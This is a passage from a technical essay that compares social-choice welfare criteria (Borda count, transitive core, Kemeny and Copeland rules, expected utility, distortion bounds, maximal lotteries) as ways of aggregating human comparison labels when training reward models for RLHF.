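q − (1 − q)(n − 1) = nq − (n − 1),

which is positive if q is greater than 1 − 1/n. With three options, Borda cannot overrule a majority of more than two thirds. With a thousand, it could in principle overrule a majority of 99.8%.

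The Borda ranking can contradict P* when the data come from one inconsistent person, but not when they come from many consistent annotators. With consistent annotators, it agrees with P* wherever P* ranks a pair, and also orders the pairs that P* leaves unranked. The reward model treats the two sources identically. A table like the one above would be evidence about the source, since it can arise only if some annotators are inconsistent or if different groups labeled different pairs.

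### The transitive core

Nishimura's criterion was designed for pairwise data and tolerates cycles in it. It starts from a relation R, where x R y means that x beats or ties y in a direct comparison. The transitive core of R ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z,

z R x implies z R y, and y R z implies x R z.

The core ranks x at least as high as y when everything that matches or beats x also matches or beats y, and x matches or beats everything that y does. Since x matches itself, x must match or beat y, so the core never reverses a direct comparison. It drops the comparison if some third option conflicts with it, as when x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Nishimura proves that the core's ranking is always transitive, though often incomplete.

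The core applies to a relation, so comparison labels must first be converted into one, which can be done in more than one way. Nishimura suggests counting a pair as a tie if the same person has chosen each option over the other. Every pair in Examples A and B would then be a tie, so all the options would be equally good under the core. He also applies the core to majority relations, in which x R y if at least half the voters prefer x to y.

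In Example A the majorities already form a consistent order, so the core ranks a above b and b above c, whereas Borda ranks b above a. In Example B the core ranks none of the three pairs. Annotators prefer x to y, but z beats x and loses to y, and a similar conflict affects the other two pairs. The core either follows a majority or drops it, but unlike P* it overrules individual choices, including the 40% that favor b over a in Example A.

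Nishimura shows that the core is the only rule that satisfies six axioms when there are at least four options. The axioms require that the rule never rank x above y unless x beats or ties y directly, and that it keep any direct comparison that isn't part of a cycle. The ranking must not depend on the options' names, and reversing every comparison must reverse the ranking. If the rule ranks x over y when the economist looks at many options, it must still do so when the economist looks at fewer. If it ranks x over y in every set of three options containing both, it must also do so in the full set.

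These axioms can preserve a lot of order. Suppose annotators compare ten responses, and a majority prefers the higher-numbered response in every pair, except that response 1 beats response 10. Every majority preference then belongs to some cycle, so discarding all the cyclic comparisons would leave nothing. The core still ranks responses 2 through 9 in order. But that one exception leaves response 10, the most promising, unranked against every other response, even though it beats eight of the nine.

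The core can even rank responses that annotators can't tell apart when comparing them directly. Nishimura considers people who can't detect small differences in quality. Suppose annotators notice a difference only if it exceeds 5 points on some quality scale, and otherwise treat the responses as tied. They can't distinguish a response worth 10 from one worth 12, but they can tell that a response worth 16 is better than the one worth 10, and can't tell that it is better than the one worth 12. The core uses such third options to rank 12 above 10. If responses cover a continuous range of qualities more than twice as wide as the threshold, the core recovers the complete order. P* would rank only the pairs that annotators can tell apart.

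For majority relations, the core ranks x above y if every voter does, and it ranks a Condorcet winner above everything else. When a compromise option narrowly loses to another, the core can still leave the two unranked. In a version of Nishimura's example with 100 voters, 49 rank five options x, a, b, c, y; 50 rank them y, x, a, b, c; and one ranks them c, b, a, y, x. Option y beats x by 51 to 49 and ties with the other three, each of which loses to x by 99 to 1. The core leaves x and y unranked, while the Borda count strongly favors x, by 3.46 to 2.01. However, if the last voter moved y to the top, y would become the Condorcet winner. Because the core uses only the direction of each majority, that one vote would be enough for it to rank y first.

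### Rewards that leave pairs unranked

A reward learner that followed either criterion couldn't output one score per response, because scores rank every pair of responses. It could output a partial order, which is a transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Or it could output the set of admissible rewards, which contains every assignment of scores that gives x a higher score than y whenever the criterion ranks x above y. Nishimura notes that one can read an incomplete ranking as the set of all complete rankings that might be the person's true preference.

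The two outputs contain the same information about the ranking for the transitive core, but they may not for P*, because a ranking by scores is always transitive and P* need not be. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, P* ranks a above b and b above c, so every admissible reward scores a above c. But the person picks c over a when offered only those two, and P* by design leaves a and c unranked. Converting P* to rewards therefore overrules a choice that P* does not overrule.

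Training could use a loss that includes only the ranked pairs:

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over pairs in which x ranks above y.

An unranked pair doesn't push either score up or down, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats a pair with evenly split labels as a tie and pulls the two scores together, as if the responses were equally good. Since the remaining pairs have no contradictory labels, developers would again need a penalty on large scores.

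A neural network trained this way would still score unranked responses, based on their resemblance to other responses or on chance. It would represent one of many admissible rewards. Developers could train several networks and trust only the rankings they all agree on, although similar networks may agree for reasons unrelated to the labels.

The set of admissible rewards can guide the policy directly. A change to the policy is a clear improvement if it raises the average reward whichever admissible reward is used. Under the core's order for Example A, this means that a must not become less likely and c must not become more likely. In the earlier example, training on Borda scores at β = 1 raised a from 50% to 54% of responses and cut c from 20% to 8%. This is a clear improvement, even though the core ranks a above b. At β = 10, where the penalty for departing from the base model is a tenth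 as strong, a fell from 50% to 28% and b rose from 30% to 72%. If a is worth 10, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, the average reward falls from 5.3 to about 3.5.

Suppose Example B also included a garbled response that annotators never choose when anything else is available. P* ranks x, y and z above it but doesn't rank those three against each other. Moving probability from the garbled response to the others is a clear improvement as long as none of the three becomes less likely. Training on P* would remove the garbled response and otherwise leave the mix alone, whereas training on Borda scores would also shift the policy toward x.

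### Whether an incomplete ranking is enough

Without the garbled response, no change to the policy in Example B would be a clear improvement under either criterion. Nishimura himself calls a rule "likely useless" if it avoids mistakes only by never ranking anything. Bernheim concedes in the 2008 paper that P* is "not especially discerning" when choices are highly ambiguous, and comparison labels are ambiguous for nearly every pair.

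Bernheim argues in the 2016 paper that the ambiguity reflects the limits of what economists know. Choosing a complete ranking would hide those limits without removing them. If the result is too vague, he would have the economist look for evidence that some of the conflicting choices were mistakes. Excluding those choices can only make P* rank more pairs.

He also argues that a partial answer is often enough to make a decision. Suppose the lowest price at which someone would sell two football tickets varies between $50 and $60, depending on how the question is framed. A policy that gives this person the tickets is worthwhile if it costs less than $50 and wasteful if it costs more than $60. The ambiguity matters only if the cost is between those figures.

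The range can also be narrower than it first appears. Bernheim describes a study of default contributions to 401(k) plans, which are American retirement accounts. Workers behaved as if changing the default were extremely burdensome, but most explanations of this behavior implied that the burden would look small in another frame. The welfare estimates still differed surprisingly little between frames, because only workers who changed their contribution bore the burden, and they tended to be the ones for whom it was small.

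The defense is convincing for an economist who advises on a policy and can report that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but less so for a language model, which has to give some response. If training favors neither of two unranked responses, the base model's probabilities determine how often each appears, and nobody chose those probabilities as a judgment about which response is better. Bernheim's reply would still have some force when the labels conflict because annotators were careless or misinformed, since developers can investigate that. But evidence about mistakes won't rank the pair when the labels conflict because people want different things.

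## Criteria that count the fewest mistakes or the most majority wins

When choices conflict, every complete ranking overrules some of them, so one natural aim is to overrule as few as possible. For comparison labels, this gives the Kemeny rule, a voting rule that follows the majority on every pair whenever those majorities fit a single order. In Example A, it ranks a first, while the Borda count ranks b first. Developers can also end up with a majority rule by accident if they replace the labels for each pair with their majority vote before fitting the reward model.

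### The swaps criterion and the Kemeny rule

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the single ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. Let f(A,a) be the share of all observations in which the person faces menu A and picks a. The cost of a ranking P is

cost(P) = Σ f(A,a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a), summed over all menus and choices.

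To make a choice consistent with a ranking P, we must swap the chosen option with each available option that P ranks above it. If P is the order a, b, c, then picking b from all three requires one swap and picking c requires two. The swaps criterion selects the ranking that requires the fewest swaps, and Apesteguia and Ballester interpret that number as a measure of the welfare the person loses through inconsistent choices.

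Under the swaps criterion, a few odd choices cannot outweigh many consistent ones. In a version of one of their examples, 49% of the observations show a person picking x over y and 49% show y over z. Another 1% show z over x, and in the last 1% the person picks y from all three. The ranking x, y, z requires an average of 0.02 swaps per observation, and every other ranking requires at least 0.49. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation ranks z above x, because the person never picks x when z is available. The swaps criterion ranks x above z because of the evidence about the other pairs.

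In a menu of two, at most one option can rank above the chosen one, so the swaps criterion scores a ranking by the share of comparisons it contradicts. If all pairs are equally common, the criterion becomes the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The totals below add up the contradicted shares over the three pairs.

In Example A, the order a, b, c contradicts 40% of the comparisons between a and b, 10% of those between b and c, and 40% of those between a and c, for a total of 0.9. The Borda order b, a, c differs only in placing b ahead of a, which contradicts 60% of the comparisons between those two instead of 40% and raises the total to 1.1.

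In Example B, every order contradicts at least one majority. The Kemeny rule ranks the options x, y, z, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, the 55% who choose z over x. The shares of choices that contradict this order add up to 1.25 across the three pairs, compared with 1.45 for the Borda order x, z, y.

The smallest share of comparisons that any ranking contradicts also measures how well a single ranking can describe the data. This share is 0.30 in Example A and 0.42 in Example B. It cannot exceed 0.5, because a ranking and its reverse together contradict each comparison exactly once. Apesteguia and Ballester advise more caution about the person's welfare when the share is high, and Example B is close to the maximum.

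When the majorities agree on an order, as in Example A, the swaps criterion returns that order however often each pair appears. When they form a cycle, the result can depend on those frequencies. If annotators in Example B compared z with x more than twice as often as they compared y with z, the criterion would give up y's win over z instead of z's win over x, and z would come first. Adding two copies of x would also move x out of first place and put z there, because z's narrow win over x would then count three times.

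### How the loss treats the size of a gap

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. The loss behind the Kemeny rule is 1 if the chosen response scores lower than the rejected one and 0 if it scores higher, whatever the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the gap, which is why b's large win over c puts b ahead of a in Example A. Under the Kemeny loss, all positive gaps between b and c give the same loss, so the comparisons with c are no reason to put b above a.

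The Borda order also minimizes a count of contradicted comparisons, but one that multiplies each contradiction by the number of places between the two options. To see why, write pos(a) for a's place in the ranking, with 1 at the top. If a ranks above b, the weighted contradiction for that pair is

p(b,a) [pos(b) − pos(a)] = p(a,b) pos(a) + p(b,a) pos(b) − pos(a).

Summed over all pairs, the first two terms on the right equal the sum of each option's Borda count times its place. The last term has the same total for every ranking. The weighted count is therefore lowest when the options are ranked from highest to lowest Borda count.

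| Ranking | Contradictions | Contradictions × places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Example A: a, b, c (Kemeny) | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Example A: b, a, c (Borda) | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Example B: x, y, z (Kemeny) | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Example B: x, z, y (Borda) | 1.45 | 1.75 |

Apesteguia and Ballester define a family of such criteria, called positional swaps indices, in which the penalty for a swap depends on the two options' positions in the ranking. They suggest using these indices when an economist knows how utility falls from one position to the next. When all pairs are weighted equally, the Borda count is the index in this family that gives every step down the ranking the same penalty.

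The positional indices satisfy six of the seven axioms that characterize the swaps criterion. They violate Ordinal Consistency, which requires the penalty for a small inconsistency to depend only on how the options in the menu involved rank against each other. For a choice between a and b, it therefore cannot matter whether a third option ranks between them. Maskin's defense of the Borda count rests on the opposite view, that an option in between is evidence of a stronger preference.

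### Training a reward model to contradict few labels

Gradient-based training cannot minimize the Kemeny loss directly, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so the slope of the loss is zero. Checking every ranking is also impractical, since ten responses have 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

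An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the sudden step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve:

loss = σ(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / τ).

The temperature τ sets how gradual the step is. As τ approaches zero, the average loss approaches the share of contradicted comparisons. An and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the best-fitting scores give a Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking the reward model can express.

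This smooth loss is not convex, so training can settle on scores that are far from the best but that no small change improves. This happens partly because the slope nearly vanishes when the model strongly favors the rejected response. If τ is 1 and the chosen response scores 5 below the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of 0.99, while the smooth Kemeny loss has a slope of 0.007, about 150 times weaker. The weak slope limits the effect of mistaken labels, but it also makes the model's own mistakes harder to correct.

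The temperature also affects which criterion the model follows. As with the Bradley–Terry loss, developers need the penalty (λ/2) Σ r(a)² to keep the scores finite. If the penalty keeps the gaps small relative to τ, the curve is almost a straight line over the relevant range. The best scores are then approximately

r(a) = [2 × (Borda count of a) − (n − 1)] / (4τλ),

where n is the number of options, and they are in Borda order. With λ = 0.1, the smooth Kemeny loss ranks a first in Example A if τ is below about 1.4, and ranks b first if τ is higher. A developer who chose this loss to respect majorities could get the Borda ranking anyway.

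An and colleagues tested their losses on simulated preferences over five, seven and nine options, with a separate score for each option. The smooth Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. However, they report that Bradley–Terry was far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from consistent utilities, where the two rules should agree, so part of the difference probably comes from the training or sampling.

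Even a perfect search would produce only an order, because any scores in the same order have the same Kemeny loss. Policy training also depends on the gaps between scores. The base model from before gives a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At β = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would change these to 78%, 17% and 4%, while scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would change them to 53%, 29% and 18%, even though both sets of scores have the same Kemeny loss.

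### Majority-vote labels and the Copeland rule

The Copeland rule ranks options by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. In Example A, a wins two, b wins one and c wins none, so the order is a, b, c. In Example B, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

A common way of cleaning data turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. Suppose that several annotators label each pair, and developers keep only the majority's choice. Every win probability above 50% becomes 100%, and every one below 50% becomes 0%. An option's Borda count, computed from these new probabilities, is its number of majority wins. The Bradley–Terry fit still ranks options by Borda count, so it now ranks them by the Copeland rule, which is a different welfare criterion. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take majority votes because they regard the minority labels as noise.

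Majority labels also exaggerate the gaps between scores. With majority labels for Example A and a penalty of λ = 0.1, the fitted scores are about 3.5 for a, 1.8 for b and 0 for c. The model predicts that a beats b 85% of the time, but a actually does so 60% of the time. Policy training at β = 1 would then raise a from 50% to 90% of responses, compared with 54% under the scores fitted to the original labels.

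The ranking moves closer to Copeland as more annotators vote on each pair. If a different group of three votes each time a pair appears, and the reward model learns the average result, the majority in Example A picks a over b 64.8% of the time and b over c 97.2% of the time. b still comes first, with a Borda count of 1.32 against 1.30 for a. With groups of five, a comes first by 1.37 to 1.31. Only a vote of the whole population, or of very large groups, gives the exact Copeland rule.

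A weakness of the Copeland rule is that several options often tie for the most wins, as *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out. After a majority vote in Example B, the reward model gives all three options the same score, although x beat y by 70 to 30 and lost to z by only 55 to 45. The Kemeny rule uses those margins to break the cycle.

An and colleagues also propose a smooth Copeland loss for training on the original labels. They prove that it follows the majority only for one pair at a time. Over several pairs, the loss still weights each pair by the size of its majority, which the Copeland rule does not use. If the smoothing and the penalty both shrink to zero, the total loss is lowest for the Kemeny ranking. In Example B, the result would be x, y, z instead of a three-way tie.

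### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice if the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, though different annotators may label different pairs. Every observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, so the Borda and Copeland rankings are the same. They prove that the reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one, and that it reproduces the majority order on every pair if such an order exists.

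The proof requires finite scores. A Condorcet winner in such data never loses, so by Ford's condition developers again need to penalize large scores to keep them finite.

More seriously, the theorem concerns the majority among the labels collected, which may differ from the majority of the population. Suppose developers collect one independent label for each pair in Example A. Option a wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Option b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9, also 36%. Option c wins both 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. Option a, the population's Condorcet winner, is therefore no more likely than b to come first. If the reward model is trained on many similar prompts, each with one label per pair, it also tends to learn the average of those labels, which restores the original win probabilities and the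 Borda ranking.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement with majorities is "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of labels. They also show that the single-label assumption does not guarantee unanimity. If the three labels for three responses form a cycle, all the scores are equal, even though the only annotator who compared the first two responses preferred one of them.

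One recommendation for developers who collect several labels per pair is to fit the reward model to majority votes. If every annotator has a complete and consistent ranking, this method provably respects unanimous preferences, Condorcet winners, options that most annotators rank first, and the order given by the pairwise majorities when they form a consistent ranking. The proof assumes that each response has its own score, and some of these guarantees fail when scores depend on shared features.

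### Recovering a true preference from mistakes

The best argument for the swaps criterion applies when there is a true ranking and the conflicting choices are errors. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the criterion recovers the true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. For pairwise data, this condition means that the error rate for each pair is below 50%.

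The proof starts from any ranking that differs from the true one. Such a ranking has at least one pair of neighboring options in the wrong order. Swapping them affects only the choices between those two, and because the person chooses the better one more often, the swap reduces the number of mistakes. Repeating this step eventually produces the true ranking, which therefore has the fewest mistakes.

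The condition covers several standard models of error. In a random utility model, the person picks the option with the highest sum of value and independent noise. In a tremble model, the person usually picks the best option but sometimes overlooks it. A third model describes people for whom controlling their choices precisely takes effort. The error rates in these models may differ between menus.

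Example A satisfies the condition if the true ranking is a, b, c. Suppose that a is a long technical answer that annotators misjudge 40% of the time against either rival, while they misjudge b against c only 10% of the time. The Kemeny and Copeland rules recover the true ranking, but the Borda count puts b first, so the reward model in effect penalizes a for being hard to judge.

Guaranteeing that Borda counting gives the true ranking also requires that the better of two options do at least as well as the worse one against every third option. This holds if the chance of an error depends only on the difference in quality and shrinks as the difference grows, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. It also holds if every comparison has the same error rate. In either case, the Borda, Kemeny and Copeland rankings are the same. If the errors are independent noise with the same distribution for every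 option, these rankings also match the order of expected utility.

With a finite number of labels, the three can differ even then. If each label has the same chance q > 1/2 of being right, the probability of a dataset of N labels, given a ranking that contradicts k of them, is q^(N − k) (1 − q)^k. This is highest when k is lowest, so the Kemeny ranking is the most likely one. If errors become rarer as the gap in quality widens, a lopsided result is stronger evidence about quality than a close one, and the Bradley–Terry fit uses the evidence better. Majority votes can also be unreliable when there are few labels. If 60% of annotators prefer one option, a majority of three will choose the other 35% of the time.

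None of these rules can correct an error that most annotators make. Apesteguia and Ballester discuss people who consider each option only with some probability and then choose the best of those they considered. Suppose someone considers a good answer 40% of the time and a worse but more eye-catching one 80% of the time. The person picks the good answer 40% of the time and the worse one 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, and considers neither the other 12% of the time. The swaps criterion then ranks the worse answer higher. Apesteguia and Ballester propose a version that weights pairs of options differently, but the economist must know enough about the options to set the weights.

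The Borda count can sometimes do better against such errors because it uses indirect evidence. If the true ranking in Example A is b, a, c, a's appearance misleads 60% of the annotators who compare it directly with b, but b's large win over c is still evidence of b's quality. The table is the same whether a is hard to judge or superficially attractive, so developers would need other evidence to tell which, such as a second set of labels from experts with more time.

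### When the majority and the Borda count disagree

In the color example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the Kemeny and Copeland rules put blue first, as three of the five people do. The Kemeny order contradicts 4 of the 15 individual comparisons, and the Borda order, which puts red first, contradicts 5. Supporters of majority rule object that red would lose a direct vote to blue, while defenders of the Borda count point out that nobody ranks red last.

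When there is a cycle, third options can change how the Kemeny rule ranks a pair, so this complaint about the Borda count applies to the Kemeny rule too. If the share choosing y over z in Example B fell from 60% to 54%, the Kemeny order would change from x, y, z to z, x, y, reversing x and z even though no one had changed their mind about those two. The Kemeny rule avoids this only when the majorities already agree on an order.

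Majority rules are also more sensitive to small changes near an even split. If the share choosing a over b in Example A fell from 51% to 49%, the Kemeny and Copeland rules would move b ahead of a. Under the Borda count, b is already ahead, and the change would shift each option's total by only 0.02. The rules can diverge only so far, however, because a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against each rival. Its Borda count is therefore above average, so it can never come last in the Borda ranking.

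The case for following the majority is weaker when Example A describes one reader over 100 days, because there are no separate people with competing claims. Counting the days equally makes sense if each day's choice is an equally reliable sign of one underlying preference, but not if the reader needs a shorter answer on the 40 days when b beats a.

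## Criteria that depend on how strongly people prefer

Majority rules count every choice once, no matter how much depends on it. Expected utility, an option's average utility over annotators or circumstances, gives more weight to the choices that matter more. In the utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues chose for Example A, a has a utility of 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, so its average is 6. The averages for b and c are 2.8 and 2. Expected utility therefore ranks the options a, b, c, as the majorities do, while the Borda count puts b first.

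Other utilities fit the same table but give a the lowest average. Suppose a is worth 3.1 instead of 10 in its good contexts. It still beats b, which is worth 3 there, so every win probability stays the same. But a's average falls to 1.86, below those of both rivals. A reward model trained on the comparisons gets the same data in both cases.

### Averaging percentiles instead of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that shows exactly how the two criteria differ. Let F_z(u) be the share of options with utility below u in context z, plus half the share with utility equal to u. This is the percentile of u among the utilities in that context. Then

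expected utility of a = average over z of u(a,z),

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a,z)),

where the Borda count is now an average win rate and each option also ties with itself. The proof takes one step. Within a single context, a beats every option of lower utility and ties with its equals, so its win rate there is its percentile. Averaging over contexts gives the Borda count.

With three options, the percentiles are about 83 for the best, 50 for the middle and 17 for the worst.

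| Example A | Best | Middle | Worst | Average percentile | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 0% | 40% | 57 | 6.0 |
| b | 30% | 70% | 0% | 60 | 2.8 |
| c | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33 | 2.0 |

Percentiles put every annotator on the same scale, since each person's percentiles average 50 however strongly that person prefers some responses to others. They also compress differences at the extremes. If an annotator's utilities follow a normal distribution, a response two standard deviations above the mean is at about the 97.7th percentile. Raising it to four standard deviations adds only 2.3 points, about as much as moving a response from the median to 0.06 standard deviations above it.

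In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains an assistant to help high school students with college admissions, using its customers' judgments of which responses are helpful. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer responses that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give information about the grant low scores. Most users get slightly better answers, but the students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

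Suppose 80% of the annotators have high incomes, and that, relative to the alternative, the information is worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to everyone else. The information's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 higher than the alternative's. But annotators choose it only 20% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. The score difference would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to low-income students. The conflict arises because income is hidden context. If the prompt mentioned the student's income, the model could learn a different score for each group.

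### When the two orders agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and expected utility rank options in the same order if hidden context adds noise to each option's average utility that is independent across options and has the same distribution for all of them. The result also requires that small differences between the noise terms be possible. Of any two options, the one with the higher average then wins more than half of their direct comparisons and does at least as well against every third option, so its Borda count is higher.

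If the options' deviations are identically distributed but not independent, the option with the lower average utility can win most comparisons. Suppose the deviations of a and b are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) in three equally likely contexts, so that each option's deviation is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a's average utility is 0.5 higher than b's, b still wins in the first two contexts, which make up two thirds of comparisons.

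The condition is plausible for careless clicking, which affects all responses alike. It fails when some responses are more controversial than others, as response a is in Example A. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a case with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. At 0.8 and above, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. Every option's expected utility therefore equals its number, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count. The percentile formula gives the option numbered 1, which has the highest expected utility, the same Borda count as the option numbered 0.45.

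### Why comparisons cannot identify expected utility

No training method can always rank options correctly by their average value to people from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two populations. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Both populations choose b half the time. Any method that always gives the same output for the same data will therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them, even with unlimited comparisons.

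Halpern and colleagues note that the problem remains when annotators choose with some randomness, unless the probability of choosing a response increases linearly with its advantage in utility. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition because its curve is logistic.

One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish people who are indifferent from people who are evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but more informative data can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can identify how preferences are distributed in the population, under mild assumptions about the structure of those preferences. Asking annotators for the best of three responses can also reveal much more than asking about pairs, and the time they take to answer gives some indication of how strong their preferences are. The strength ratings that developers commonly discard could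 also help, although one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

### Reasons not to count intensity

Even perfect data about one person's preferences would not show how to compare them with another's. Multiplying all of an annotator's utilities by ten doesn't change their choices, but gives them ten times the influence on the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends adding up utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and it is indifferent whenever all its members are, its welfare function must be a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. The Borda count's percentile scale is one way to set them, and arguably a fair one when nothing is known about how much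 each person has at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Suppose one annotator in a thousand is a fanatic who gains 1,000 units of utility from a response, while each of the others loses 1. The response then has the higher expected utility, but the Borda count would rank it lower because 999 annotators prefer the alternative. A similar worry arises when the table describes one person on different days, because their strongest preference may come from a day of anger or craving.

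Counting intensity also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze a model that is trained on pooled labels and then answers in proportion to the choices it predicts. If annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, anyone can pull the model toward their own view by choosing more consistently than their preferences warrant. Someone with a slight preference might honestly pick a response 60% of the time, which is 10 points above an even split. Always picking it would put them 50 points above and have five times the effect. If all annotators already choose their preferred response every time, no one can exaggerate further, and honest labeling is the best strategy in this model. This does not hold for a policy that seeks the highest score, because people can still gain by misreporting their rankings under the Borda count.

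Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, also depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, as average utility does. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

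### How much welfare comparisons can lose

If comparisons cannot identify the best response, the next thing to ask is how bad the chosen one can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. The distortion of a training method is the highest possible value, over all populations, of

(average utility of the best policy) / (average utility of the policy the method produces),

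given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 that it can end up with a third of the achievable utility.

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses response a over response b with probability σ(η[u(a) − u(b)]), where η measures how reliably users choose what they prefer. If a user's utility is 1 for one response and 0 for the other, they choose the better one 73% of the time when η is 1 and 99.3% of the time when η is 5.

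Noise of this kind makes comparisons more informative, because people who barely care choose almost at random. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the grant information is worth 1 to the 20% of annotators with low incomes and 0 to the rest, while the alternative is worth 0 to the low-income annotators and 0.1 to the rest. The average utility is then 0.2 for the grant information and 0.08 for the alternative.

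| η | Choices that favor the grant information | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 41.5% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The grant information wins when η is 1 because the high-income annotators are nearly indifferent, but it loses when η is 10 because they choose more consistently. If annotators made no errors, the comparisons would contain no information about how strongly they prefer one response to another, and the distortion of the Borda count would have no upper limit.

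The third column applies when each user provides a single comparison and there are many responses. Its formula is

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The bound comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest when two responses are almost equally good and flattens as the gap grows, so a unit of utility affects the choices more when it is spread over many weak preferences than when one strong preference contains it all.

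Gölz and colleagues prove the bound with a population of this sort. For η = 5, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other users value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Users then split evenly between any two responses. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and each of the others about 0.010, but no method can tell from the comparisons which response is special.

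Without a penalty for departing from the base model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most D(η)² and, when η is large, at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

Limiting how far the policy may move from the base model can make the distortion much worse, so that it grows exponentially with η. The construction works roughly as follows for η = 10. For 99.9% of users, response a is worth 0.1, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. For the other 0.1%, b is worth 1, and a and c are worth 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it almost every time. If c is 2,000 times as common in the comparison data as a or b, this small difference gives b a higher score than a. Suppose the base model produces a and b equally often and c almost never. A policy that must stay close to the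 base model cannot switch to c, so training moves it toward b. The average utility of b is 0.001, about a hundredth of a's.

This failure requires comparison data that differ greatly from the base model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as they roughly do if developers sample the comparisons from the base model. If some pairs can appear more often than they would under independent sampling, the distortion has no upper limit at any fixed η. All of these figures are worst cases, not estimates of the loss in an actual dataset.

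### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A policy can give different responses with different probabilities instead of following a ranking. A maximal lottery is a set of such probabilities, chosen directly from the table of win probabilities without first scoring the responses. On average, annotators prefer a response drawn from the lottery to one drawn from any other set of probabilities at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists, by the theorem that guarantees an optimal strategy in games like rock-paper-scissors.

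If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in Example A it picks a. In Example B it picks x with probability 2/7, y with 1/7 and z with 4/7. This lottery wins against x exactly 50% of the time, since y beats x 30% of the time, z beats x 55% of the time, and drawing x is a tie, which counts as half a win. Option z gets the largest share because it beats x only narrowly, so it takes a lot of z to balance the other pairs. A reward model would rank x first, and a policy trained hard on its scores would give mostly x, which loses to z 55% of the time.

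Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. For open-ended text, developers approximate this policy by training it against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues explain that a penalty for moving away from the base model can apply to both the policy and its opponent.

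Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D(η), the lowest possible. The proof is short. Because of the shape of the logistic curve, any two responses x and y satisfy

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) U(x) − [σ(η) − 1/2] U(y),

where U is average utility. The same holds for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero when x is the Nash policy and y the best one. Rearranging gives

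U(best) / U(Nash) ≤ (η/4) / [σ(η) − 1/2] = D(η).

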